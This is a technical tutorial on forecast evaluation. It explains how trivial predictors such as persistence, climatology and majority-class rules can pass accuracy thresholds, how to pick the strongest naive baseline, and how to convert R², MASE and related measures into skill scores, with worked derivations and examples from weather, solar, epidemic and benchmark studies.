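# Detecting trivial predictors that pass accuracy thresholds in forecasting models

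## What trivial predictors are and why accuracy thresholds let them through

A forecasting model uses the data available at one moment to estimate a value at a later one, such as tomorrow's temperature or next month's unemployment rate. The output may be a number, or a yes or no about an event such as rain or a default. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) calls the last data point available to the model the forecast origin. The lead time is how far beyond that point the forecast reaches. For seasonal outlooks, the World Meteorological Organization's *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)* instead counts lead time from the day of issue to the start of the period the forecast covers, so a winter outlook issued a month before winter has a one-month lead.

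Model builders usually test a forecasting model by splitting the data at a date. They fit the model to the earlier part, the training set, and score its forecasts on the later part, the test set. They split by date because a random split would let the model train on data from after some of the dates it has to forecast, which it could never do in real use. Often the model must then reach an accuracy threshold, a fixed score such as an R² above 0.9 or 95% of forecasts correct, before anyone accepts it.

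An accuracy threshold is easy to state and automate, but it does not separate the quality of the model from the difficulty of the series, and the score depends on both. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by a working group of meteorologists, distinguishes accuracy, the agreement between forecast and outcome, from skill, which is accuracy relative to some unskilled forecast. It notes that weather forecasts may become more accurate simply because the weather is easier to forecast. A trivial predictor follows a fixed rule, such as repeating the last value, and has learned nothing else from the data, yet it can score very well on an easy series.

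### The usual accuracy measures

Here y is an observed value, ŷ is its forecast, ȳ is the mean of the observed values in the test set, and avg is an average over the test set.

- Mean absolute error: MAE = avg(|y − ŷ|). This is the average size of a miss, in the units of the data.
- Root mean squared error: RMSE = √avg((y − ŷ)²). It has the same units but puts more weight on large misses. Without the square root it is the mean squared error, MSE.
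- Mean absolute percentage error: MAPE = 100 × avg(|y − ŷ| / |y|). It expresses each miss as a percentage of the observed value, and makes little sense for series that pass near zero.
- Correlation: r = Σ(y − ȳ)(ŷ − m) / √(Σ(y − ȳ)² × Σ(ŷ − m)²), where m is the mean of the forecasts. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether forecasts and outcomes rise and fall together. A constant offset does not lower it.
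- R², the coefficient of determination: R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)². A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast of ȳ every time scores 0, and a worse forecast than that scores below 0.
- Percentage correct: 100 × (number of correct forecasts) / (number of forecasts), for events and categories.

All of these should use the test set. The course slides *Forecasting in R* distinguish forecast errors on the test set from residuals, which are the errors on the training data.

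### The rules, and how they end up in a test

The simplest rule, the persistence forecast, repeats the last observed value, so the forecast made at time t for time t + h is y_t. Another rule predicts the long-run average, or the average for the time of year. Forecasters in many fields call this climatology, a term borrowed from meteorology. For categorical outcomes, the rule is to always predict the most common category, or majority class. For a rare event, that means always predicting that it won't happen.

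Persistence and the historical mean are the two extremes of one forecasting formula. In *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting*, Voyant, Notton and colleagues (2022) define the forecast as the mean plus α times today's departure from the mean. This gives persistence when α = 1 and the historical mean when α = 0.

Forecasters often run one of these rules openly as a legitimate baseline, which they call a naive forecast.

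A degenerate model is a trained model, possibly a very large one, whose outputs have become nearly the same as those of a trivial predictor. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training reduces error, and when the inputs hold little information beyond the last value, the outputs with the lowest error are close to that value. Hewamalage and colleagues observe that on such series, including stock prices and wind speeds, complex methods usually follow the series much as the naive forecast does, and improve on it by small percentages if at all.

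Some code is described as a model in its name, comments or write-up but only returns the last value, the average or "no". For example, a function called "predict" might load a neural network but then return the last row of the function's input. The programmer may have forgotten to replace a placeholder, or this may have been the easiest way to pass the threshold.

These cases call for different responses. A naive forecast needs no repair, a degenerate model may need better inputs or may be a sign that there is little to learn, and misdescribed code raises questions about whoever wrote it. But their forecasts are the same or nearly the same, and an accuracy threshold uses only the forecasts.

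### What the last value earns for free

Suppose the series is stationary, meaning here that its mean, its variance σ² and its autocorrelations do not change over time. The autocorrelation ρ at the chosen lead time is the correlation between y_t and y_{t+h}. The error of the persistence forecast is y_{t+h} − y_t. Both terms have the same mean, so the error averages zero and its mean square equals its variance:

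MSE = Var(y_{t+h}) + Var(y_t) − 2 Cov(y_{t+h}, y_t) = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

Forecasting the mean every time has an MSE of σ², and over a long test set R² compares the forecast with exactly that:

R² = 1 − 2σ²(1 − ρ)/σ² = 2ρ − 1

The correlation needs no algebra. The forecast is y_t and the outcome is y_{t+h}, so their correlation is ρ by definition.

| Autocorrelation ρ at the lead time | MSE of persistence | RMSE of persistence | R² | Correlation with the outcome |
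|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | σ² | σ | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.4σ² | 0.63σ | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.1σ² | 0.32σ | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.02σ² | 0.14σ | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Persistence passes an R² threshold of 0.9 on any stationary series with ρ above 0.95. Many series reach that if the observations are close enough together. If a series has an autocorrelation of 0.5 from one day to the next, decaying geometrically in between, persistence has an R² of 0 one day ahead. One hour ahead, ρ is 0.5 to the power 1/24, about 0.97, and the same forecast method has an R² of 0.94. Sea surface temperature is a practical case because it shows strong day-to-day persistence. *Transferable Dual-Stream Representations for Mesoscale-Preserving Sea Surface Temperature Downscaling* (2026) warns that a model may achieve an RMSE that appears excellent simply by replicating persistence.

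The formula's extremes agree with independent results. At long lead times ρ falls to 0, so the MSE becomes 2σ² and the RMSE is √2 times that of climatology. *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (2024) reports that persistence errors saturate at this level. The worst case in *Prediction in Projection* (2018) is a square wave that flips at every time step, so a forecast that repeats the last value is always wrong. For this wave, ρ = −1 and R² = −3.

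The result also applies to forecasts other than persistence. Any forecast with no overall bias and the same variance as the observations has an R² of 2r − 1, where r is its correlation with them. WMO notes that such a forecast has a lower MSE than climatology only if r exceeds about 0.5. In *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, Murphy (1992) set out the mean squared errors of both naive forecasts and remarked that the conditions under which each is more accurate had been in the meteorological literature for over 30 years, with little effect on practice.

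Some software and papers report the squared correlation as R². Persistence then scores ρ², which is always at least as high as the 2ρ − 1 it scores under the standard definition. At ρ = 0.5 the two scores are 0.25 and 0, but at ρ = 0.95 they differ by only 0.0025.

A worked example in Gogas (2026), in *4Cast Lab*, uses simulated data to forecast next month's unemployment rate from five other economic series. Out of ten model configurations, validation on the training data picked gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees. Its R² over the 58 test months was 0.873, which looks like a success on its own, but simply repeating the last observed value scored 0.916. A threshold of 0.85 would accept both forecasts, and a threshold of 0.9 would accept the repeated value but reject the trained model.

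### Series that wander or trend

Stock prices and exchange rates have no fixed mean, so σ² and ρ have no fixed values and the formula does not apply as it stands. R² divides the squared error by the spread of the test values around their own mean. For these series, that spread tends to grow with the length of the test period, while the error of a one-step forecast near the last value does not, so a longer test period tends to raise that forecast's R².

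The standard example is the random walk, y_{t+1} = y_t + ε_t, where the steps ε are independent of each other and average zero. If the steps have variance s², the one-step MSE of persistence is s², and the expected variance of n consecutive values around their own mean is about ns²/6. R² is one minus the ratio of the first to the second, or roughly 1 − 6/n, which is 0.90 for a test of 60 days, 0.976 for 250 days and 0.994 for 1,000. Individual runs vary around these figures, sometimes widely, but a longer test period tends to raise the score.

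A model can therefore pass even if it is less accurate than persistence. Suppose a model predicts the last value plus independent random noise, with half the standard deviation, s, of a daily step. Its MSE is 1.25s², 25% higher than that of persistence, but its R² over 1,000 days is still about 0.99.

A steady trend has a similar effect. If a series rises by the same amount b at every step, the persistence forecast is always too low by b. Its correlation with the outcome is still exactly 1, and its R² over n observations is 1 − 12/(n² − 1), which exceeds 0.9 once n reaches 12.

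A threshold on percentage error does not rule out persistence, because the percentage error of persistence depends on the size of a typical step relative to the level. If an index near 5,000 moves by about 40 points a day, persistence has a MAPE of about 0.8%. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (Sitaula and Opitz, 2026) reports that using the last value as the forecast for daily S&P 500 closes gave a MAPE of 0.817% and a correlation of 0.9973. Forecasting the mean can also pass a MAPE threshold. On a series that never strays more than 4% from its mean, this forecast has a MAPE below 5%, though its R² would immediately show the problem.

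All of this assumes that the forecast origin moves forward through the test set, so that persistence always repeats a recent value. If the origin stays fixed at the end of the training data, persistence predicts the last training value for the whole test period and loses most of its advantage on a series that moves far from that value. A reported score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which set-up produced it.

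### Events that seldom happen

In yes-or-no forecasting, if an event occurs on a fraction p of occasions, always predicting "never" is correct on a fraction 1 − p. Its accuracy is 95% for an event with a frequency of 5%, and 99% for one with a frequency of 1%. With more than two categories, the accuracy of the majority-class rule is the share of the largest category. Unlike ρ, p does not depend on the lead time, so "never" is as accurate a year ahead as a day ahead.

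In JWGFVR's made-up year of daily rain forecasts, it rained on 105 of 365 days. The forecasts were right on 304 days (83%), while forecasting "no rain" every day would have been right on 260 (71%). The difference is easy to see because rain is common. For an event that occurs on four days a year, always forecasting "no" would be 98.9% accurate, which leaves almost no room for a better forecast to score higher. JWGFVR warns that the most common category heavily influences the percentage correct, a flaw that critics of John Finley's tornado forecasts had noticed in the 1880s. It also gives clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season as an example of a forecast with high quality but little value.

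### When the trivial predictor is the best forecast

A trivial predictor can be the best forecast available. On a random walk, that predictor is persistence, which repeats the last value. The next step averages zero whatever has happened before, so a forecast that differs from the last value by d has an expected squared error of s² + d², where s² is the variance of the steps. This error is smallest when d = 0. Hewamalage and colleagues stress that any apparent gain over persistence on such a series is luck, and a large enough test set should show this. The historical mean can also be the best forecast, and Voyant and colleagues recommend it when successive values are unrelated.

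Exchange rates come close to a random walk. Duke University's course notes, *Simple forecasting models*, examine 4,006 daily values of the dollar-euro rate from 1999 to 2014 and find almost no autocorrelation in the daily changes. The notes explain that if traders could predict the next move, they would already have bid the price up or down to match. The typical daily change was 0.00778. Since the variances of independent steps add up, the typical error from using the last value as the forecast k days ahead grows as 0.00778 × √k, or about 0.04 after 25 days. *Prediction in Projection* reports that sophisticated econometric models of exchange rates have not consistently outperformed this forecast.

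An analyst who forecasts an exchange rate by repeating yesterday's value may be doing the right thing, but the forecast can still be described misleadingly. "We use the last value, and it is typically off by 0.008" is accurate and useful to anyone who has to plan around the rate. "Our neural network forecasts the rate with a correlation of 0.99" implies that the network has learned something about where the rate will go next. The correlation is no evidence of that, because repeating the last value also achieves 0.99.

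## Choosing the naive forecasts to compare a model with

A trivial predictor can pass an accuracy threshold on an easy series, so a model's score means little until someone has run the trivial predictors on the same data. The choice of trivial predictor also matters, because a model that beats a weak one may still be no better than a stronger one. Beck, Dovern and Vogl (2025) observe in *Mind the Naive Forecast!* that machine learning studies of macroeconomic and financial series mostly compare new methods only with other complex models.

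The evaluator first lists every naive forecast that someone who knows the series might reasonably try, then runs them all on the model's own test set, at the same lead time and with the same preprocessing. The reference forecast, which the model has to beat, is the one with the lowest error on whichever measure will decide whether the model is acceptable. If the model forecasts at several lead times, each needs its own reference forecast, because the strongest naive forecast for tomorrow may not be the strongest for next month.

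### The candidates

Here y_t is the last observed value, h is the number of steps ahead, m is the number of steps in a season (24 for hourly data with a daily cycle), and c is the long-run average or the average for that time of year.

- Persistence: y_t.
- Seasonal naive: y_{t+h−m}, the value from the same point in the previous season. If h is larger than m, go back by further whole seasons until the value is one already observed.
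- Drift: y_t + h × (y_t − y_1)/(t − 1). This extends the straight line from the first observation to the last.
- Climatology: c, estimated from the training data.
- Blend of persistence and climatology: c + α(y_t − c), with a weight α between 0 and 1.

For yes-or-no events the candidates are different, such as the event's base rate or a market price.

The drift forecast accounts for a steady trend, which persistence always lags behind. Drift makes no error on a series that rises by the same amount at every step.

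The error formula for persistence, 2σ²(1 − ρ), also holds for the seasonal naive forecast, but with ρ taken at lag m instead of lag h. The forecast whose lag has the higher autocorrelation is therefore more accurate. For hourly electricity demand, persistence is usually better one hour ahead. Twelve hours ahead, the last value comes from the opposite half of the day, so the value from the same hour a day earlier is likely to be more accurate.

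The names of naive forecasts are not standard. The review *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) uses "persistence" for both a forecast that repeats yesterday's value for the same hour and, at very short lead times, one that repeats the latest value. Most other fields would call the first of these seasonal naive. Anyone who reports a comparison with "persistence" should therefore give the formula.

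### Running them on equal terms

A naive forecast may use only the data available at the forecast origin, a rule that is easy to break in day-ahead forecasting. At 9 a.m. today, a forecaster predicting the value for 3 p.m. tomorrow does not yet have today's 3 p.m. value, so the latest observation for that hour is yesterday's, 48 hours before the target. The solar review uses a 48-hour gap in its day-ahead reference. A 24-hour gap would give the naive forecast information that the model did not have.

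Preprocessing can make a series easier to forecast. Suppose daily values are independent, and an analyst replaces them with a seven-day moving average before training a model. Consecutive averages share six of their seven days, so their autocorrelation is 6/7, or about 0.86, and persistence has an R² of about 0.71. If the model forecasts the smoothed series, the naive forecasts must also be for the smoothed series. Comparing the model's error on smoothed data with a naive error on raw data would attribute the effect of the smoothing to the model.

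The two sets of forecasts must also cover the same times. Solar forecasters usually leave out the night, when irradiance is zero and easy to forecast. Voyant and colleagues describe two common filters: removing hours with irradiance below about 10 Wh/m², or removing hours when the sun is less than 5° to 10° above the horizon. Either is acceptable if it is applied to both the model's forecasts and the naive ones.

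An evaluation also needs a rule for dates for which the model returns no forecast, since dropping them could remove the hardest cases. In *WHATIF-BENCH*, a benchmark for forecasting under changed conditions, Ashok, Parmar and colleagues (2026) had large language models write forecasts as text. If a model still had no usable answer after ten attempts, they scored the last observed value instead. No language model needed this substitution on more than 16 of 37,665 tasks.

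### Blending persistence and climatology

Forecasters generally agree that the reference should be the most accurate naive method. Meteorologists normally choose either persistence or climatology, but Murphy argued that a linear combination of the two is more accurate than either and should therefore be the reference.

The algebra is brief. Take a stationary series with mean 0 and variance 1, and forecast α times the last value. The mean squared error is

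avg((y_{t+h} − αy_t)²) = 1 − 2αρ + α²

Setting α to 1 gives persistence, with an error of 2(1 − ρ), and setting it to 0 gives climatology, with an error of 1. The error is lowest, at 1 − ρ², when α = ρ.

| Autocorrelation ρ at the lead time | Persistence, 2(1 − ρ) | Climatology, 1 | Blend, 1 − ρ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.96 |

Persistence is less accurate than the average once ρ, the autocorrelation at the forecast's lead time, falls below 0.5. Since ρ usually falls as the lead time grows, persistence tends to become a weaker reference. At long lead times, a model that does little more than predict the average can therefore look skilful compared with persistence, as can happen with drought forecasts made months ahead.

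The blend helps most when ρ is 0.5, where its squared error is 25% lower than that of persistence or climatology. At ρ = 0.9 it is only 5% better than persistence, and at ρ = 0.2 only 4% better than climatology. A model with a mean squared error of 0.6 on a series with ρ = 0.5 has an error 40% below that of persistence or climatology, but only 20% below that of the blend. Murphy expected the skill scores of many operational weather forecasts to fall similarly if forecasters used the blend as their reference.

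The blend is also the natural reference for catching degenerate models. If a network trains to minimise squared error, and the last value is the only useful input, its best linear forecast is the blend, which is the average plus ρ times the last departure from the average. On a series with ρ = 0.5, such a network would have a 25% lower mean squared error than either persistence or climatology. Only a comparison with the blend would show that all it had learned from its inputs was how far to shrink the last value towards the average.

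The analyst estimates ρ from the training data and uses the estimate as α. For a seasonal series, c should be the average for the time of year, and ρ should be the autocorrelation of the departures from that average, because otherwise ρ partly measures the seasonal cycle.

A naive forecast can also use several simple predictors together. Knaff and Landsea (1997), in *An El Niño–Southern Oscillation Climatology and Persistence (CLIPER) Forecasting Scheme*, used regression to combine persistence, climatology and the recent month-to-month trend into a forecast of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. They left out any predictor based on physics because they wanted the best possible "no-skill" forecast for more sophisticated methods to beat.

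### References built for particular fields

**Solar power.** The height of the sun is known in advance, so a solar model can beat plain persistence just by raising its forecasts in the morning and lowering them in the afternoon. A fairer reference assumes that the cloudiness will persist, not the output. *Omnivision forecasting* (2022) gives the formula

ŷ(t + h) = y(t) × clr(t + h) / clr(t)

where y is the measured irradiance, meaning the solar power reaching each square metre, and clr is the irradiance that a clear-sky model calculates for a cloudless sky. Suppose clr is 400 W/m² at 9 a.m. and 700 W/m² at 11 a.m., and the sensor reads 300 W/m² at 9 a.m. Plain persistence forecasts 300 for 11 a.m. Clear-sky persistence assumes that three quarters of the possible sunlight will keep getting through, and forecasts 525. The formula fails at night, when clr is zero, so Voyant and colleagues go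 back to the last daylight reading. They also cap the forecast at a fixed multiple of the clear-sky value, between one and two.

Alonso-Suárez, Aicardi and Marchesoni-Acland (2022), in *Analysis of persistence-based solar irradiance forecasting benchmarks*, compared several naive forecasts at four sites in south-eastern South America. They used the clear-sky index, the measured irradiance divided by the clear-sky value. With hourly data, the blend of persistence and climatology had the lowest RMSE of the naive forecasts at every lead time and almost matched a regression on the last five values. With 10-minute data it was still the best naive forecast, although an average of recent index values came close for the first hour. It made little difference whether they tuned the naive forecasts on the previous year or on the test year.

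The results differed for absolute error. With 10-minute data, the average of recent values had the lowest error, provided the number of values suited the lead time. Simple persistence of the index was also competitive up to about three hours ahead. The weight α = ρ minimises squared error, but for skewed data such as cloudiness, another forecast can have a lower absolute error. A model judged by an MAE threshold may therefore need a different reference from one judged by an RMSE threshold.

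Hydrologists often score river-flow models with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which has the same formula as R². Coderre, Knoben and colleagues (2026) note in *The impact of benchmark selection on spatial patterns of model evaluation metrics* that its benchmark is the mean observed flow. This is a very weak reference for a river that snowmelt fills every spring. If the yearly cycle accounts for 70% of the variance in flow, a forecast that repeats the average for each calendar day has an efficiency of about 0.7. Comparing a model with the calendar-day average is a much better test of whether it has learned anything specific to this year's flow.

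*What can we learn from 100,000 freshwater forecasts?*, an analysis of an ecological forecasting competition, uses the historical mean for the same day of the year as its baseline, calculated separately for each site and variable. The baseline's range of uncertainty comes from the spread of the past observations. The organisers chose this baseline to suit the observed behaviour of the variable being forecast.

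**Epidemics.** A new disease has no past seasons to average, so the organisers of COVID-19 forecasting hubs, which collect forecasts from many teams, used persistence. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* describes the US hub's baseline. Its central forecast is last week's number of reported deaths, with a range around it based on past weekly changes. The baseline needs a range because the teams submit whole distributions. The European hub used a similar rule, according to *The influence of ensemble size and composition*.

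This simple rule was sometimes hard to beat. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* reports that most models had difficulty improving on it for case numbers in late 2020, when governments were changing restrictions quickly. In early 2021, most models did beat it for most targets. Across both periods, the combined forecast of all the teams' models did not beat the last value for cases three and four weeks ahead. Similar results in the United States led the hub there to temporarily suspend its combined case forecasts at longer lead times.

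### How far the choice changes the verdict

The share of models that beat a baseline depends partly on the year. In FluSight, the US influenza forecasting programme, Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2023) found that 6 of 23 models beat the baseline in the 2021–22 season and 12 of 18 did in 2022–23. But the choice of baseline can matter more. *Mind the Baseline*, a 2025 preprint, tested ten baselines on data from the COVID-19 and influenza hubs. For the same influenza forecasts, the share of models that beat the baseline ranged from 10% to 93%, depending on the baseline.

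None of the ten baselines met all of the study's criteria. Those with well-calibrated ranges, which contain the outcome about as often as they should, did not necessarily forecast well. So when models submit distributions, choosing the strongest baseline requires first deciding what the forecasts need to be good at. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* also says that the right baseline for epidemic forecasts is not obvious.

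WhatIf-Bench tests whether models can use known future conditions. Ashok and colleagues took series from simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks, and changed some of the variables that drive them. A model is given the past effects of such changes and must forecast the effect of another one. The main reference repeats the last value and ignores the drivers. The alternative reference is a linear regression on the drivers. It fits a coefficient to each driver, so it is a simple model rather than a naive forecast, but a practitioner would probably try it first. Each score below is the percentage of the reference's error that a forecaster removes.

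| Forecaster | Against the last value | Against linear regression |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (high reasoning effort) | 72.5% | 63.1% |
| TimesFM-3 | 61.6% | 46.9% |
| TiRex-2 | 46.7% | 26.7% |
| XGBoost | 42.9% | 21.9% |
| Linear regression | 26.2% | 0% |
| Last value | 0% | −35.5% |

Claude Opus 4.8 is a general language model, TimesFM-3 and TiRex-2 are large models trained in advance on many time series, and XGBoost is a method based on decision trees. Every model scores much lower against the regression, but their order stays the same. This is nearly guaranteed because the benchmark takes the geometric mean of each model's error relative to the reference, so changing the reference multiplies every model's result by the same factor, apart from small effects of a limit on extreme ratios. In other studies the order can change, as it did in *Mind the Baseline*. This can happen, for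 example, when a study takes an ordinary average of relative errors over many series, because the series on which the reference does best then count for more.

When the future repeats past conditions, the regression is the stronger reference, with an error 49.0% lower than the last value's. When the drivers move outside their past range, its error is 6.7% higher than the last value's, and every model then scores slightly better against the regression. Ashok and colleagues keep the last value as their main reference because its forecast does not depend on the drivers, which makes scores easier to compare across conditions. This is sensible for a leaderboard, but for accepting or rejecting one model, it would be better to use whichever reference is harder to beat, which is the regression for repeated conditions and the last value for new ones.

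They also tried 34 variants of their regression baselines, and the best gained 7 to 9 percentage points. But they picked the best variants by their test scores, so they do not consider them valid baselines. Picking the best naive forecast on the test set has a similar problem, since its lead may be partly luck. With four or five fixed rules and a long test period, the effect should be small, and it makes the test slightly harder for the model to pass.

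**Seasonal naive forecast.** *IND-Eval* (Haugland, Gulin and colleagues, 2026) assembled 187 industrial forecasting tasks from nine public datasets and used the seasonal naive forecast as the reference. The researchers found no fixed cycle to use in five of the datasets, including oil wells, offshore drilling and tablet manufacturing, so they set the season to one step, which makes the seasonal naive forecast identical to persistence. On the other four, the error of persistence was 2.05 times that of the seasonal naive forecast for electricity meters, 1.74 times for solar plants, and 1.28 times both for electricity transformers and for a microgrid (a small local power network).

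These averages understate the difference for data with a daily cycle. Two of the eight electricity tasks use daily or weekly data, where the two forecasts are again identical, so the average ratio for the other six must be about 2.6.

The choice between these references can make a modest result look impressive. On the solar data, TimesFM-3 had the lowest error of the three models tested, 13% below that of the seasonal naive forecast and 50% below that of persistence. According to TS-Arena's *Statistical Baselines*, the notes to a public leaderboard, a large pretrained model that loses to the seasonal naive forecast is almost certainly misconfigured or affected by a data problem. That suspicion is reasonable for electricity or sunlight. It would be too harsh for a model that narrowly loses to persistence on an exchange rate, since the loss may only be bad luck.

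**The average as a weak reference.** In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) forecast the share of the next month's LiveCodeBench problems that each of 28 language models would solve. LiveCodeBench is a collection of programming problems with release dates, and they used 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. The usual practice of pooling all past problems into a single score amounts to forecasting the historical mean.

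| Forecast of next month's score | Mean absolute error on LiveCodeBench | Mean absolute error on other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Historical mean | 0.155 | 0.0216 |
| Persistence | 0.085 | 0.0174 |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.091 | 0.0137 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.088 | 0.0134 |

Chronos-2 is another large pretrained forecasting model. On LiveCodeBench, its error is 43% lower than the historical mean's but about 4% higher than the error from repeating last month's score. If the mean were the only reference, Chronos-2 would look like a clear success.

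On the other benchmarks, persistence is a weaker reference than simple exponential smoothing. Chronos-2 beats persistence by 23% but exponential smoothing by only 3%. Exponential smoothing averages past values, giving the most weight to the latest ones, so it suits monthly scores that vary a lot at random around a slowly changing level. It is easy to add to the candidates and useful whenever single observations are noisy.

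### Whether persistence deserves a score of zero

Some people object to using persistence as the zero point of a skill score. They argue that the last observation is real information, and that a forecast that uses it well has some skill. Professional forecasters do issue such forecasts. Barnston et al. (2010) describe a seasonal climate forecasting system that needs sea surface temperatures as an input. For tropical oceans outside the Pacific, in seasons when these temperatures seemed hard to predict, the forecasters used damped persistence because they had nothing better. This method takes the latest month's departure from normal and shrinks it over time, so it is the same as the blend of persistence and climatology.

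The objection is correct that persistence can be valuable. When ρ is 0.9, it is very useful to someone who would otherwise rely on long-run averages, because it removes 80% of the squared error. A farmer deciding whether to use forecasts at all could reasonably use climatology as the baseline.

Someone judging a model, by contrast, wants to know whether it adds anything to a rule that is trivial to apply. If the skill score used climatology as its zero point, a model that copied the last value would score 0.8 on that same series and could pass a threshold on the skill score, just as it passes one on R². When a model scores zero against the strongest naive forecast, its forecasts may still be useful, but the naive forecast is equally accurate. Publishing the errors of all the naive forecasts next to the model's error lets readers make the comparison that matters to them.

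## Computing a skill score and reading it

Once the evaluator has chosen a reference forecast, a skill score turns the comparison with it into one number. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, gives the general formula:

SS = (A_model − A_reference) / (A_perfect − A_reference)

Here A is any measure of accuracy, and A_perfect is the value that a perfect forecast would get. The score is therefore the model's improvement over the reference as a share of the largest possible improvement. A perfect forecast has an error of zero, so for squared error the formula becomes

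SS = 1 − MSE_model / MSE_reference

A skill of 0.25 means that the model's squared error is a quarter lower than the reference's. The score has a maximum of 1 but no minimum. A model with half the reference's squared error scores 0.5, and one with twice as much scores −1.

The skill score also depends on the error measure. If the MSE skill is 0.25, the model's RMSE is √0.75, or about 0.87, times that of the reference, so the RMSE skill is only 0.13. Mayer and Yang (2024) write in *Potential root mean square error skill score* that meteorologists have long used the MSE version, while solar forecasters mostly use the RMSE version. A reported skill of 0.25 is therefore ambiguous unless the author names the measure.

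Models usually can't reach a score of 1. Wheatcroft points out that nobody can observe the starting state of a system like the atmosphere perfectly, so even a flawless model would make errors. Suppose the reference has an MSE of 2 and the unpredictable part of the next value has a variance of 1.4. In the long run no model can score above 0.3, so a score of 0.25 is close to the best possible. The evaluator rarely knows this limit, so a low positive score isn't evidence of a poor model.

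### Converting R² to skill

R² is 1 − MSE/V, where V is the variance of the test values, so MSE = (1 − R²)V. If the model and the reference share a test set, V cancels:

SS = 1 − (1 − R²_model) / (1 − R²_reference)

Take a test set with a variance of 100 on which persistence has an MSE of 2.

| Forecast | MSE | R² | Skill against persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 2 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Model A | 5 | 0.95 | −1.5 |
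| Model B | 1.5 | 0.985 | 0.25 |

All three pass a threshold of "R² above 0.9", although model A has two and a half times the squared error of repeating the last value. On this series, an R² of 0.9 corresponds to a skill of −4, so a model could pass with almost five times the squared error of persistence.

Rearranging the formula also gives a better threshold. A model needs an R² of at least 1 − (1 − s)(1 − R²_reference) to reach a skill of s. For a skill of 0.25, that is 0.985 here, but only 0.625 on a series where persistence has an R² of 0.5.

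Gogas's unemployment model, whose R² of 0.873 fell short of the repeated value's 0.916, has a skill of −0.51.

The conversion works because R² is itself a skill score, with the mean of the test values as its reference. It does not work if the software reports the squared correlation as R². The same formula changes the reference of any skill score based on a ratio of errors. It takes the scores of the model and the new reference, both measured against the old reference, and gives the model's skill against the new one.

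For papers that report only a correlation, Mayer and Yang derive a similar formula:

potential SS = 1 − (1 − r²) / (1 − ρ²)

Here r is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, and ρ is the autocorrelation at the lead time. The result is the MSE skill the forecasts would have against the blend of persistence and climatology if they were first rescaled to minimise squared error.

Potential skill separates a forecast's information from its scaling. Mayer and Yang used a year of solar power forecasts from 32,400 variants of a physical model. The forecasts optimised for squared error had an actual RMSE skill of 36.1%, against 33.7% for those optimised for absolute error, but their potential RMSE skills were almost equal, at 36.4% and 36.1%. A badly biased forecast can also have a high potential skill, so potential skill can't replace actual skill in an acceptance test.

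### Related measures

Several fields compare a model with a naive forecast under other names.

- Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, like R², is the MSE skill against the test-period mean. The conversion above turns it into skill against a stronger reference.
- Theil's U, from economics, is in its simplest form RMSE_model / RMSE_persistence. Values below 1 beat persistence, and the MSE skill is 1 − U². Model A has a U of 1.58 and model B 0.87.
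- Relative MAE is MAE_model / MAE_reference. One minus this ratio is the MAE skill.
- Mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the model's test MAE by the average error of a naive forecast on the training data.

Economists also use the name Theil's U for a second statistic, often written U1, which divides the RMSE by the sum of the root mean squares of the forecasts and the outcomes. U1 runs from 0 to 1 and does not involve persistence. On a series that stays far from zero, almost any sensible forecast has a U1 close to 0.

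### Why a MASE below 1 does not show that a model beat persistence

The formula for MASE is

MASE = avg over the test set(|y_t − ŷ_t|) / avg over the training set(|y_t − y_{t−m}|)

With m = 1, the denominator of MASE is the one-step error of persistence. With m set to the length of a season, it is the error of the seasonal naive forecast. Mayer and Yang describe MASE as similar to an MAE skill score but more restricted. Its numerator and denominator come from different periods, and often from different lead times. A MASE of 1 therefore does not necessarily mean that the model matches the naive forecast, although many readers interpret it that way because MASE looks like a relative MAE.

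Suppose a share price moves by an average of 2 a day in the training period and 1 a day in the test period. Persistence, which repeats the last value, has a test MAE of 1. A model with a test MAE of 1.5 has a 50% higher error, but its MASE is 0.75, which looks like a 25% improvement. MASE divides the test MAE by the training-period average of 2, so persistence has a MASE of 0.5.

With longer forecasts, the opposite mistake is common: reading a MASE above 1 as a failure to beat persistence. On a random walk with normally distributed steps, the MAE of persistence grows with the square root of the lead time. Averaged over lead times of 1 to 12 steps, persistence has a MASE of about 2.4, so a model that scores 2.0 has beaten it. *A Verifier from the Past* (Choudhry, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pretrained model Chronos-2 has an average MASE of 1.63 on the fev-bench benchmark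 when it sees only the series it is forecasting. In its official result, which also uses related variables, Chronos-2 is 35.5% better than the seasonal naive forecast.

Dividing the model's MASE by the naive forecast's MASE on the same test set compares the two directly. For a single series, the training-data scale cancels, leaving the relative MAE.

### Skill scores for forecasts with a range

Many models forecast quantiles, such as a value that the outcome should stay below 90% of the time. If f is the forecast for quantile level q, the quantile loss is 2q(y − f) when the outcome y is above f and 2(1 − q)(f − y) when it is below. If the forecast for the 90% quantile is 100, an outcome of 110 gives a loss of 18 and an outcome of 90 gives a loss of 2. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the average of this loss over all levels between 0 and 1, and benchmarks usually approximate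 it with nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9. A lower CRPS is better, and one minus the ratio of the model's CRPS to the reference's is again a skill score.

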